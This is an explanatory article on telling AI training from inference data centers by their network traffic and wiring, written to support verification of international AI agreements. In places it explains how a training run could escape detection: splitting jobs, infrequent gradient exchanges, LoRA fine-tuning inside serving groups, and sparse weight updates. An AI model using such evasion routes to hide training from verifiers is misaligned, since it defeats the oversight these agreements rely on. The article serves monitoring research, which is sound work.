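# Telling AI training facilities from inference facilities by their networks

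## What training and inference require of a facility

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Operators use these chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. Inference, also known as serving, runs the finished model to answer requests. Both need many chips at once, often of the same kinds, but the chips exchange data differently. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators for a single computation, while inference is divided among many small groups of chips, and the groups exchange almost no data with each other.

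The difference matters for policy because some proposed rules would restrict training but not inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for such an international agreement and notes that it would require a way to distinguish training from inference on the monitored hardware. A facility's network is one candidate for telling them apart, since an observer might be able to see, measure or limit it.

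### The workloads

The first stage of training a new model is pretraining, which is what people usually mean by a "training run". The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

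In the next stage, post-training, a developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage can now be very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a four-week reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 GPUs that produced more than 100 million attempts. Generating the attempts is inference in every technical respect, and only the updates to the weights are training.

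Inference for users has two phases. The model first reads the whole prompt in one pass (prefill). It then writes its answer one token at a time (decode), keeping its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them.

### Why one chip is not enough

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many NVIDIA H100 chips are needed to hold Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, for inference and for training. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which the paper counts 80% as usable. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, so inference needs at least 13 H100s before any allowance for working memory. Training needs more memory per weight because the chips must also hold the gradients (the proposed change to each weight) and the running values of the optimizer, the algorithm that applies those changes. The weights,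 gradients and optimizer values, together called the training state, take up 16 bytes per weight, or about 6.5 terabytes in total, which requires 102 H100s.

Time is a much harder constraint than memory. Training a model of this kind takes roughly 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in 60 days with chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18,500 H100s, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

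An inference site can hold just as many accelerators as a training site. The figure of 13 chips is for one copy of the model, and a popular service runs as many copies as its traffic demands. The site does not need all of its accelerators to work on the same problem.

Engineers split the work in four main ways, and usually combine several:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. In training, the copies then combine their gradients in an exchange known as an all-reduce, so that every copy makes the same update.
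- **Tensor parallelism** divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among several chips, which must merge their partial results before they can go on.
- **Pipeline parallelism** assigns consecutive layers to different groups of chips. Results pass from group to group as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". The experts sit on different chips, and the software sends every token to the ones it needs and collects the results.

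These methods put very different demands on a network. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, write that data parallelism moves about as much data as the whole model contains, but only once per update. Tensor parallelism moves smaller pieces far more often, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and it becomes much less efficient over slow links. Inference uses tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism much as training does. Data parallelism works differently in inference, because copies of a model that answer separate requests have no gradients to combine and so no reason to synchronize.

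### Three networks in one building

Scale-up links, the fastest and shortest connections, join the accelerators in one server or rack closely enough for tensor parallelism. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters in which every server has eight GPUs on such links. Newer designs extend the links across a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs with NVLink, at a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second, according to Shainer's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, an article on NVIDIA's blog.

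The back-end network connects accelerators across servers and racks. In the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe, it uses InfiniBand, a networking technology from supercomputing, and carries the gradients that accelerators exchange. Ten racks of two servers each form a well-connected group called a pod, and traffic between pods must pass through another layer of switches. Operators sometimes economize on the upper layers. Meta built zones in which any GPU can send to any other at full speed, but deliberately oversubscribed the layer that joins the zones, giving it less capacity than the zones could send into it (Meta, 2024). Meta's scheduling software places each job so that little traffic crosses between zones.

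The front-end network is a data center's ordinary network, normally Ethernet. It carries training data from storage, checkpoints (copies of the model's state, saved in case of a failure), logs and management traffic. In an inference facility it also carries users' requests and the replies.

A facility for inference needs scale-up links and a front-end network. How much back-end network it needs depends on the model and on how many GPUs the scale-up links join, so the contrast with training is less clear. Xu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, reported 32 GPUs as the smallest unit for reading prompts, which is more than one eight-GPU server can hold. By the same arithmetic as for Llama, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would need 88 H100s at two bytes per weight, or 11 servers with fast links between them. On NVIDIA's later B200, with 180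 gigabytes of memory, they would need 39 GPUs, which would fit in a rack-sized scale-up system of 72.

### One training step and one request

In the arrangement that Xu and colleagues derive from Meta's report, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B occupies 128 GPUs during training. The copy is divided into 16 pipeline stages, and the eight GPUs in each stage split the computation for every layer in that stage. Meeting the 60-day target takes 145 copies, or 18,560 GPUs.

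A step begins when storage servers send each copy of the model its share of a batch of text over the front-end network. Within a stage, the eight GPUs compute a layer, merge their results over the scale-up links and move on to the next layer. When a stage has finished its layers, it passes the result to the next stage over the back-end network. After the last stage, the software compares the model's predictions with the actual text and works back through the stages to compute the gradients. All 145 copies then combine their gradients over the back-end network and apply the same update. In the basic form of the method, no copy can begin the next step until that exchange is complete, so the slowest transfer determines the speed of the whole job (Meta, 2026).

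A user's request to the same model arrives over the front-end network, and routing software assigns it to one copy of the model, which in Meta's reported deployment runs on 16 H100s in two servers. The eight GPUs in each server merge results at every layer over their scale-up links. The first server sends its output to the second, and the reply returns over the front-end network. The model has 126 layers, so if each requires two exchanges, as Xu and colleagues assume, each token of the answer requires 252 exchanges in sequence. These exchanges involve only the 16 GPUs running that copy, and other copies handle other requests separately.

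Reinforcement learning fits neither description well, and developers organize it in more than one way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pools of GPUs for training and inference on a shared high-bandwidth network, over which the trainer sends updated weights to every inference copy. The inference pool generates the attempts that the model is trained on, using a serving system that also handles customers' requests. An observer could correctly identify this pool's computation as inference but mistake its purpose, which may be to support training. In the system behind *Avalon-M1* (2026), each GPU alternates between generating attempts and training on them, so there are no separate pools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as developers draw more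 capability from fine-tuning and from extra computation at the time of use.

### Who is looking

How much anyone can learn about a facility depends on their access to it. Outsiders, such as rival governments or independent research groups, cannot enter the site and rely on satellite images, building and power permits, trade records and data on the electricity grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists infrared imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among the methods a state can use without another state's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds information that suppliers of data center equipment publish or disclose privately. Most of this evidence concerns the existence, size and equipment of a site, and a determined operator can degrade it by building underground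 or disguising the site as some other heavy user of power. Outsiders can learn little about which programs are running, apart from what a whistleblower might report.

A cloud provider is much better placed to tell training from inference, because its own records show how many accelerators each customer rents and for how long. It can also read telemetry, the measurements that chips report about themselves. Large training jobs stand out because they occupy thousands of chips for many days. That may be good enough for a company policing its customers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that it would work between states, because the customer is then in effect the state itself, which can split one large job into many that look innocuous. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the operator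 also controls the software that reads the chips' counters, so telemetry is only as trustworthy as the operator.

The third observer is an inspector, who enters with the operator's consent, perhaps under a treaty. An inspector can trace cables, count switches, check the identifiers on chips and install instruments that the operator does not control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* considers one such instrument, a current probe that belongs to the verifier (the party checking the operator's account) and sits on the power supply of a single GPU. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, proposes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, but acknowledges that neither can verify the content of a computation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,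 traffic inside a server is likely to be of little help in telling training from inference, since both split work there. Traffic between groups of servers is more promising.

### Capability and current use

Observers of all three kinds may want to know either whether a facility could train a frontier model or whether it is training one now. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day.

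Whether a facility can train a frontier model depends on its number of accelerators, the network that joins them and its power supply. These change slowly, and changing them involves purchases and construction. Whether the facility is actually used for training depends largely on software. An operator with a full back-end network can train a model one week and serve customers the next without rewiring it. If a facility clearly lacks the means to train a frontier model, it isn't training one, but having the means doesn't show that it is.

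Wasil and colleagues make a similar distinction between unauthorized data centers, which exceed some agreed limit on computing capacity or networking, and unauthorized training runs. They think inspectors could detect the data centers by visiting, but would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect the training runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic and make it deliberately, so that their proposals will still work if it proves true. If it does, a site too small to train a frontier model alone may still be part of a group that can.

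Governments have reasons to want to know both what a data center can do and what it is used for. Harack and colleagues observe that states often refuse to bind themselves unless they can tell whether others are bound too. Governments need to know a data center's capability if an agreement caps what data centers can do, and its use if the agreement allows large data centers but restricts large training runs. Harack and colleagues treat the choice of which stage to regulate (training, fine-tuning or inference) as one of the main decisions for negotiators. They do not expect outside observation to settle questions of use, because a state's rivals cannot reliably see the details of its computing, but they value it for catching sites that a state has not declared.

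The UN board lists the allocation of computing power between training and inference among the claims that an operator could verifiably demonstrate, with some cooperation, today or in the near future. It also describes a reporting scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would check the notice before granting access to large numbers of chips. This scheme depends on providers being able to recognize a large training run that nobody has declared.

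Developers would benefit from being able to show that they are keeping to the rules without handing over their models, data or customers' requests. The board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location and computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, so every form of verification carries some risk. The risk is likely to be lower for a company whose site could not train a frontier model, because it only has to prove facts about its chips and cables and allow occasional checks that they have not changed. A company with a fully connected site has to account for what its machines are computing for as long as the agreement lasts.

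## How much data each workload sends between machines

The gap between gradient traffic in training and text traffic in inference depends on how many weights the model has, how long a training step takes and how fast a serving group handles text.

### Gradient traffic in training

With one gradient for each weight, a model with P weights produces P × b bytes of gradients per step, where b is the number of bytes per gradient (two in the usual 16-bit formats). If a step takes T seconds, each copy of the model must send, on average,

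P × b ÷ T bytes per second,

and receive the same amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses this figure as its baseline. It describes a system in which a central server collects the gradients from every copy, averages them and sends back the result.

Large clusters more often use a ring all-reduce. The p copies form a ring, and each cuts its gradients into p pieces. Partial sums travel around the ring until each copy holds one finished piece, and the finished pieces then travel around until every copy has them all. Avesani and colleagues calculate that each copy sends 2 × (p − 1) ÷ p times the size of the gradients. With two copies, that equals the size of the gradients. With a hundred, it is almost double, and adding more copies barely increases it.

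These rates are averages over a whole step. The data moves in bursts that can come close to the full speed of the links, separated by periods of computation when little data moves. An instrument therefore has to average over several steps to recover P × b ÷ T.

Each server in a copy of the model exchanges gradients only for the weights it holds, so if n servers share the weights equally, each handles 1/n of the copy's gradient traffic. Llama 3.1 405B has about 810 GB of gradients and took 6.2 seconds per step, so each copy's traffic was 131 GB/s in each direction. Divided among the copy's 16 servers, that is about 8 GB/s per server before applying the ring factor.

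Splitting a copy of the model also creates traffic between its parts. For every token, each pipeline stage sends 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, to the next stage, which sends back a gradient of the same size. At Llama's training speed, that adds about 0.7 GB/s in each direction between adjacent stages. Tensor parallelism moves much more data. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 needs 48 exchanges of 50 megabytes for each mini-batch when eight GPUs share every layer. Eight full copies of the same model would exchange 256 megabytes once every two mini-batches, roughly a twentieth as much. The traffic unique to training is thus often the smaller part of what a training cluster moves, and most of the rest has a counterpart in inference. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents an inference simulator, applies the same ring factor to tensor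 parallelism in inference.

### A ratio of about 100,000

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its 16-bit gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. If each training step takes 10 seconds, a node that holds one copy of the model sends 134 GB/s and receives the same amount. The total is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹.

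The researchers base their inference estimate on a node of 72 accelerators, each handling 10,000 tokens per second. A token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, so two bytes are enough to identify it. The node's text traffic is therefore 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 MB/s. Training moves about 93,000 times as much data, counting one direction only. The researchers also ran a small experiment on two nodes and found a gap of similar size.

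*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a ratio of 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 405B, based on 131 GB/s of gradients and 85 KB/s of text for a group of 128 H100s. The gradient figures in the two examples are almost the same. The ratios differ because the Llama calculation uses Meta's reported prompt-reading speed of about 310 tokens per second per GPU, while the later example assumes 10,000.

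Serving speed is therefore the first assumption to test. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source serving system, processed 26,156 input tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models. At that speed the ratio falls to about 36,000. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports only 8,450 input tokens per second for a whole server of H20s, a much weaker chip. If 72 chips each ran as fast as one of those H20s, the ratio would be close to 900,000.

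The length of a step matters more, and the developer has some control over it. With a fixed batch of text, using fewer copies gives each one more to process between exchanges. A 60-second step would cut the ratio to about 16,000, but a run that used a sixth as many copies to achieve this would take six times as long. A larger batch also lengthens the step, though beyond a certain size it adds little to what the model learns. Each of the remaining assumptions could change the ratio by a factor of about two. Gradients may take one byte or four, a token of plain text may take four bytes instead of two, and the ring factor almost doubles the training figure. With one-byte gradients, a 60-second step, the fastest serving speed and four bytes per token, the ratio is still about 1,500. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which copies train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, can reduce it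 much further.

The comparison also assumes that a 72-chip node holds exactly one copy of the model in training. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state of a 671-billion-parameter model is 10.7 terabytes, slightly more than 72 of NVIDIA's B200s provide if 80% of their memory is usable. DeepSeek spread each copy over many more chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, with 16 pipeline stages and each stage's experts divided among 64 GPUs, so each full set of experts occupied 1,024 GPUs. With a 10-second step, the gradients passing in and out of any 72 of those GPUs would average about 9 GB/s each way, about 6,500 times the text traffic of the serving node. But the run also had to send tokens between servers, because each stage's experts were divided among eight of them.

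### Serving that moves more than text

The 1.4 MB/s figure holds only if everything except prompts and answers stays inside the group. Several ordinary ways of running a model send other data outside it. The table estimates average one-way traffic for 72 accelerators, again using the 671-billion-parameter model.

| Workload | What leaves or enters | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All gradients, every 10 seconds | 134 GB/s |
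| Text serving, self-contained group | Prompts and answers | 1.4 MB/s |
| Serving with experts spread over many servers | Tokens' internal values, at every layer | Up to 1,800 GB/s |
| Reading prompts for another group | Cached context | 51 GB/s |
| Loading the model once a day | All weights | 16 MB/s |
| Generating for reinforcement learning | All weights, every five minutes | 4.5 GB/s |
| The same, sending only changes | About 0.8% of weights, with their positions | 0.1 GB/s |
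| Fine-tuning a small adapter | Gradients for 0.2% as many weights, every 10 seconds | 0.3 GB/s |

Spreading a model's experts over many servers has the largest effect on traffic between machines. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the model's developers, reports that each token goes to nine experts in each of 61 layers, carrying about 7,000 numbers at one byte each on the way out and two bytes each on the way back. One token therefore causes about 11.5 megabytes of traffic, several million times its own size. vLLM, another open-source serving project, cites benchmarks of 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in deployments over several servers joined by InfiniBand. At that speed each GPU would send about 25 GB/s, compared with under 2 GB/s for its share of the gradient traffic in the worked example.

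That multiplication gives an upper bound, because some of a token's experts may be on the same server as the token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the SGLang team's earlier deployment on 96 H100s, which processed 52,300 prompt tokens per second per server. At 11.5 megabytes per token, that would have generated about 600 gigabytes of traffic per second, 50% more than eight links of 400 gigabits per second can carry. Much of the traffic must have stayed inside servers, or the software must have avoided sending it. The remainder could still easily exceed the gradient traffic of a training run.

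Engineers can hide the delay this traffic causes by computing while data is being sent, but this doesn't reduce the traffic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that if computing and sending overlap fully, each GB/s of bandwidth supports 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a chip performing 1,000 trillion operations per second would still need about 160 GB/s. Xu and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 needs 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator to complete the exchange within a millisecond.

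Operators have a commercial reason to keep the experts together. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the theoretical limit on answer speed at 67 tokens per second over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, compared with about 1,200 inside a 72-GPU rack joined by NVLink. If the whole model fits in such a rack, the expert traffic never reaches the back-end network and the ratio of 100,000 applies again. If it doesn't fit, heavy traffic between servers can come from either workload, and the traffic between complete copies of the model distinguishes them.

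Many operators now process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, because processing prompts mostly needs arithmetic and generating answers mostly needs fast memory. The first set must then send the second the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the prompt. In ordinary attention, the cache's size in bytes per token is 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a 4,000-token prompt produces a cache of 1.3 gigabytes in Llama 3 70B and 0.27 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache.

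DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token. A 72-chip group that only read prompts, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip, would send out 51 GB/s, which would lower the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 93,000 to less than 3. At the 18,471 input tokens per second per GPU that the SGLang team reached with 16-bit attention, the group would send about 93 GB/s. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports measurements in the same range. A server of eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced cached context at about 60 gigabits per second from 32,000-token prompts. Nine such servers, with 72 GPUs in total, would send 67 GB/s, whereas the gradients of that 229-billion-weight model would need only 46 GB/s with a 10-second step.

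Newer models with hybrid designs produce less data because most of their layers keep a small state of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the prompt. The four hybrid models in the same tests produced between 1 and 8 gigabits per second per server. The researchers also modeled a service that sends only its longer prompts to a separate cluster of 32 H200s. Using measured speeds for a hybrid model with a trillion weights, they calculated that this cluster would send out an average of 13 gigabits per second, which an ordinary link between data centers can carry. Scaled to 72 chips, that is 3.7 gigabytes per second, about a fiftieth of what the model's gradients would require but thousands of times more than text.

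Operators can avoid this traffic by placing both kinds of machine in the same group. They have had little reason to do so, since *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found that the bandwidth already installed in data centers was enough to carry it. Cached context does flow in only one direction, from the machines that read the prompt to the machines that write the response, whereas training machines send and receive gradients in equal amounts.

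Image and video generation is a smaller problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured peaks of about 700 KB/s while their test cluster generated one 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image every two seconds. Video caused less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. The cluster had only four older GPUs. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, 72 of them might send 13 to 25 MB/s, depending on how many of the original four were producing the images. That is at most 1/5,000 of the gradient traffic in the worked example, though faster chips would narrow the gap.

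Loading a model moves 1.34 terabytes in 16-bit form, as much as one exchange of gradients. If a model is loaded once a day, this traffic averages 16 MB/s, ten times the text traffic. A training run with 10-second steps moves 1.34 terabytes 8,640 times a day, so a daily total distinguishes training from inference, even though a brief measurement during loading might not.

### Reinforcement learning

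In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts send the trainer mostly text, and the trainer sends back updated weights, which are far larger. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a full update of a 671-billion-parameter model at 1,342 gigabytes. With an update every five minutes, an interval assumed here for illustration, each copy of the model that generates attempts would receive 4.5 GB/s on average, one-thirtieth of the gradient traffic in pretraining.

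Most of that data is redundant. The trainer stores the weights as 32-bit numbers, but the generators use 16-bit numbers, and a single step usually changes a weight too little to alter its rounded 16-bit value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that the 16-bit value stays the same unless the change exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. They found about 99% of the values unchanged from one step to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found at least 98% unchanged in models of up to 671 billion weights.

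A trainer can therefore send only the changed values and their positions, and the generators can reconstruct the new model exactly. For the 671-billion-parameter model, this reduces an update to about 31 gigabytes, or 0.1 GB/s if updates are sent every five minutes. Further compression could roughly halve that. Hu and colleagues projected the time savings for this model from measurements on a smaller one with 106 billion parameters. On 128 H100s, updating the smaller model over ordinary networking took 2.3 seconds instead of 45.6.

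Miahi and Belilovsky tested the idea over the public internet by training a 7-billion-parameter model with generators in many places. Each update averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. Developers had already trained models over slow links without this saving. In an earlier run that Miahi and Belilovsky cite, sending 62 gigabytes of weights to the generators took 14 minutes on average, or about 74 MB/s.

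The machines that do the training still exchange gradients, about 99% of which are nonzero. A 32-billion-parameter model has 128 gigabytes of gradients in 32-bit form. Miahi and Belilovsky cut traffic between trainers more than a hundredfold by combining less frequent exchanges with the rounding trick, but only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The saving may not carry over to pretraining, because the rounding trick depends on the very small steps typical of reinforcement learning, and larger steps change more of the 16-bit values.

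On the network, the trainers therefore look like a pretraining cluster, perhaps a small one, and if they all fit in one well-connected group, they send no gradients outside it. The generators, which may make up most of the chips, differ from ordinary inference servers mainly in the updates they receive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same difficulty arising if developers use most of their computing power to generate synthetic training data and only a small fraction for weight updates.

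### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. For a d × d grid of weights, the adapter consists of two thin grids with 2 × d × r numbers in total, where r is a small number the developer chooses. If d is 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, and r is 16, the adapter is about 0.2% of the size of the original grid.

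Only the adapter has gradients to exchange, so P in the traffic formula is the number of adapter weights. An adapter with 0.2% as many weights as the 671-billion-parameter model would produce 2.7 gigabytes of gradients per step, or 0.27 GB/s with a 10-second step. That is 500 times less than full training but nearly 200 times the text traffic of the serving node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA and reinforcement learning as possible exceptions to the rule that training needs fast links, but leave the measurements to future work.

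Fine-tuning needs averages of this kind only if it uses more than one copy of the model. The original weights need no gradients or optimizer values, so one copy with its adapter needs little more memory for weights than the same model in service, plus room for each batch's intermediate results. A group of chips built to serve a model can therefore often fine-tune it this way without exchanging gradients with other groups, and an observer could not detect the training from traffic between groups.

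## What an inspector can read from the network layout

An inspector who can open racks and follow cables can work out which accelerators could exchange data and how fast, but not how much data they are exchanging. To do this, the inspector finds the back-end network, traces its layers of switches, identifies the largest group of accelerators joined at full speed, and calculates the bandwidth each accelerator has across the whole site.

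### Finding the back-end network

Back-end cables run from network adapters that serve the accelerators, while front-end cables run from adapters that serve the rest of the server. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster that keeps the two networks physically separate so that storage traffic cannot delay gradient traffic. The cluster's front-end network provides about 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for each server.

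In some designs, scale-up links run between racks, so an inspector who counts every cable between racks as back-end would include them by mistake. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 ordinary processors in one scale-up network, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server. Only the accelerators use the second network, the back-end, which links the system to others like it. A third network connects the system to the rest of the data center.

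The scale-up network of Google's TPU 8t, a training chip, connects 9,600 chips in 300 racks. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, earlier TPU generations had no dedicated back-end network, and traffic between pods used Google's general data-center network. An inspector looking for a separate back-end network at a site with those earlier chips would have found none, even though Google trained large models on them.

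Fast storage can be supporting evidence of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained those models using 7,500 storage servers that together sustained 2 terabytes per second and peaked at 7. Thousands of GPUs saved checkpoints at the same moment, in bursts that saturated the storage network. Inference doesn't produce such bursts, but an operator may have other reasons to buy fast storage.

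### Tracing the layers

Most back-end networks have a leaf-spine design. Each server connects to a leaf switch, usually in or near its rack, and each leaf switch connects to several spine switches, so traffic between any two leaves passes through one spine. Larger sites add a third layer. If every layer has as much capacity going up as coming down, engineers call the network a fat tree. They call the whole family Clos networks, including those with less capacity in the upper layers.

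The number of ports on a switch determines how large a fat tree can grow. A leaf switch with k ports uses half of them for accelerators and half for spине switches, so it serves k/2 accelerators. Two layers can serve k²/2 and three layers k³/4. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) assumes switches with 128 ports, so one switch serves 64 accelerators, two layers serve 8,192 and three layers serve 524,288. An inspector can therefore estimate the maximum size of a network by looking up a switch's port count from its model number and counting the layers.

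An inspector can find the oversubscription ratio by counting the links on each side of a switch. If a leaf switch has 96 links to accelerators and 32 equally fast links to spine switches, its accelerators can send only a third of their full rate to the rest of the site when all of them send at once. Some designs, including Google's newest, divide the network into several parallel planes, each with its own switches. An inspector who traces only one plane will underestimate the total bandwidth.

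An inspector can also learn from how servers connect to leaf switches. In rail-optimized wiring, the first GPU in every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. Each set of same-numbered GPUs forms a rail. Copies of a model usually keep the same part on the same-numbered GPU, so most gradient exchanges stay on one rail. ByteDance used a three-layer network of this kind to connect more than 10,000 GPUs, according to the 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*.

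A cheaper version, rail-only wiring, omits the connections between rails, so data can change rails only inside a server, over the scale-up links. The AMD cluster uses this layout for training, and its builders accept a slight loss of speed unless their software avoids traffic between rails. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) calls rail-only wiring inadequate for serving mixture-of-experts models, because tokens must travel between experts on any pair of chips. Rail-only wiring is therefore one of the few layouts that suggest a site was built for training. It is weaker evidence if the scale-up groups are large enough to hold all of a model's experts, since expert traffic then never reaches the rails.

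### Measuring bandwidth across the site

Meta's 2024 cluster shows how the last two steps work. Each rack held 16 GPUs in two servers, connected to one switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs. Within a pod, every GPU could send to any other at its full 400 Gb/s, or 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A third layer joined eight pods, about 24,000 GPUs, with an oversubscription ratio of 1:7.

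The pod was therefore the largest group of GPUs connected at full speed. To find the cross-sectional bandwidth per accelerator, an inspector divides the site into two equal halves with the least network capacity between them, adds up the capacity from one half to the other, and divides by the number of accelerators in one half. Inside a pod, the result is 50 GB/s per GPU. Between four pods and the other four, it is 50 ÷ 7, or about 7 GB/s.

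That was enough for training. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B occupied 128 GPUs, so a pod could hold 24 copies, and only the gradient exchange had to cross between pods. By the formula in the previous section, this exchange averages about 1 GB/s per GPU. The ring method and Meta's use of 32-bit gradients raise this to about 3 GB/s, less than half of what the top layer could carry. Meta trained the model at 41% of the chips' peak speed on 16,384 GPUs, which need at least six pods, and at 43% on 8,192 GPUs. It attributes the lower speed on 16,384 GPUs to each copy receiving a smaller share of each batch.

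The largest full-speed group is therefore a poor guide to the largest possible training run. An inspector needs to know whether such a group can hold a complete copy of a model with its training state, and whether the network layers above it can carry that model's gradients.

Meta's next network was larger and less oversubscribed. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for the Llama 4 generation that keeps three layers in each building but reduces oversubscription between zones from 1:7 to 1:2.8. The top layer in each building connects directly to the top layers in the others, also at 1:2.8. If each GPU still has a 400 Gb/s link, the cross-sectional bandwidth is about 18 GB/s per GPU, even between buildings. An inspector who saw only one building would see only part of the machine, so the trace has to follow cables that leave the building.

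The same paper offers a way to check a cable map. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay was seven times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. If the operator agreed to run a short test program, an inspector could use such steps in delay to locate the network's layers, and could measure their capacity with a test at full load.

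### Torus networks and Google's two TPUs

A torus network connects each chip directly to its neighbors. In a three-dimensional torus, every chip has six links, and the rows wrap around so that the last chip in a row connects to the first. McClure and colleagues compared this layout with the fat tree on three data exchanges common in training. The fat tree was usually faster with many chips, but the torus was faster when every chip had to collect data from all the others, because each chip has more links of its own.

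The cross-sectional measure makes a torus look worse for training than it is. If 1,024 chips are arranged 8 × 8 × 16, cutting the long side in half severs 64 links in the middle and 64 more where the rows wrap around. Those 128 links serve the 512 chips in each half, which is a quarter of a link per chip. Since each chip has six links, the cut can carry only 1/24 of what the chips can send. An inspector would read that as severe oversubscription in a fat tree. But *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) calls the torus highly efficient for the traffic between neighbors that is typical of training dense models, those without separate experts. A single bandwidth threshold would therefore treat the two layouts unequally.

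Google now makes the TPU 8t for pretraining and the TPU 8i for serving and post-training. An inspector looking inside an open server could tell them apart by counting the stacks of memory on each chip, since the 8t has six and the 8i has eight.

Their networks differ too. The 8t uses a torus, and a new back-end network called Virgo connects more than 134,000 of the chips through two layers of switches without oversubscription. Google gives Virgo's total cross-sectional bandwidth as 47 petabits per second, which must count both directions. Half of that, divided among the 67,000 chips on one side of the cross-section, is about 350 Gb/s per chip, close to the 400 Gb/s that xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* reports. If the total counted only one direction, each chip would have 700 Gb/s, more than its links could carry.

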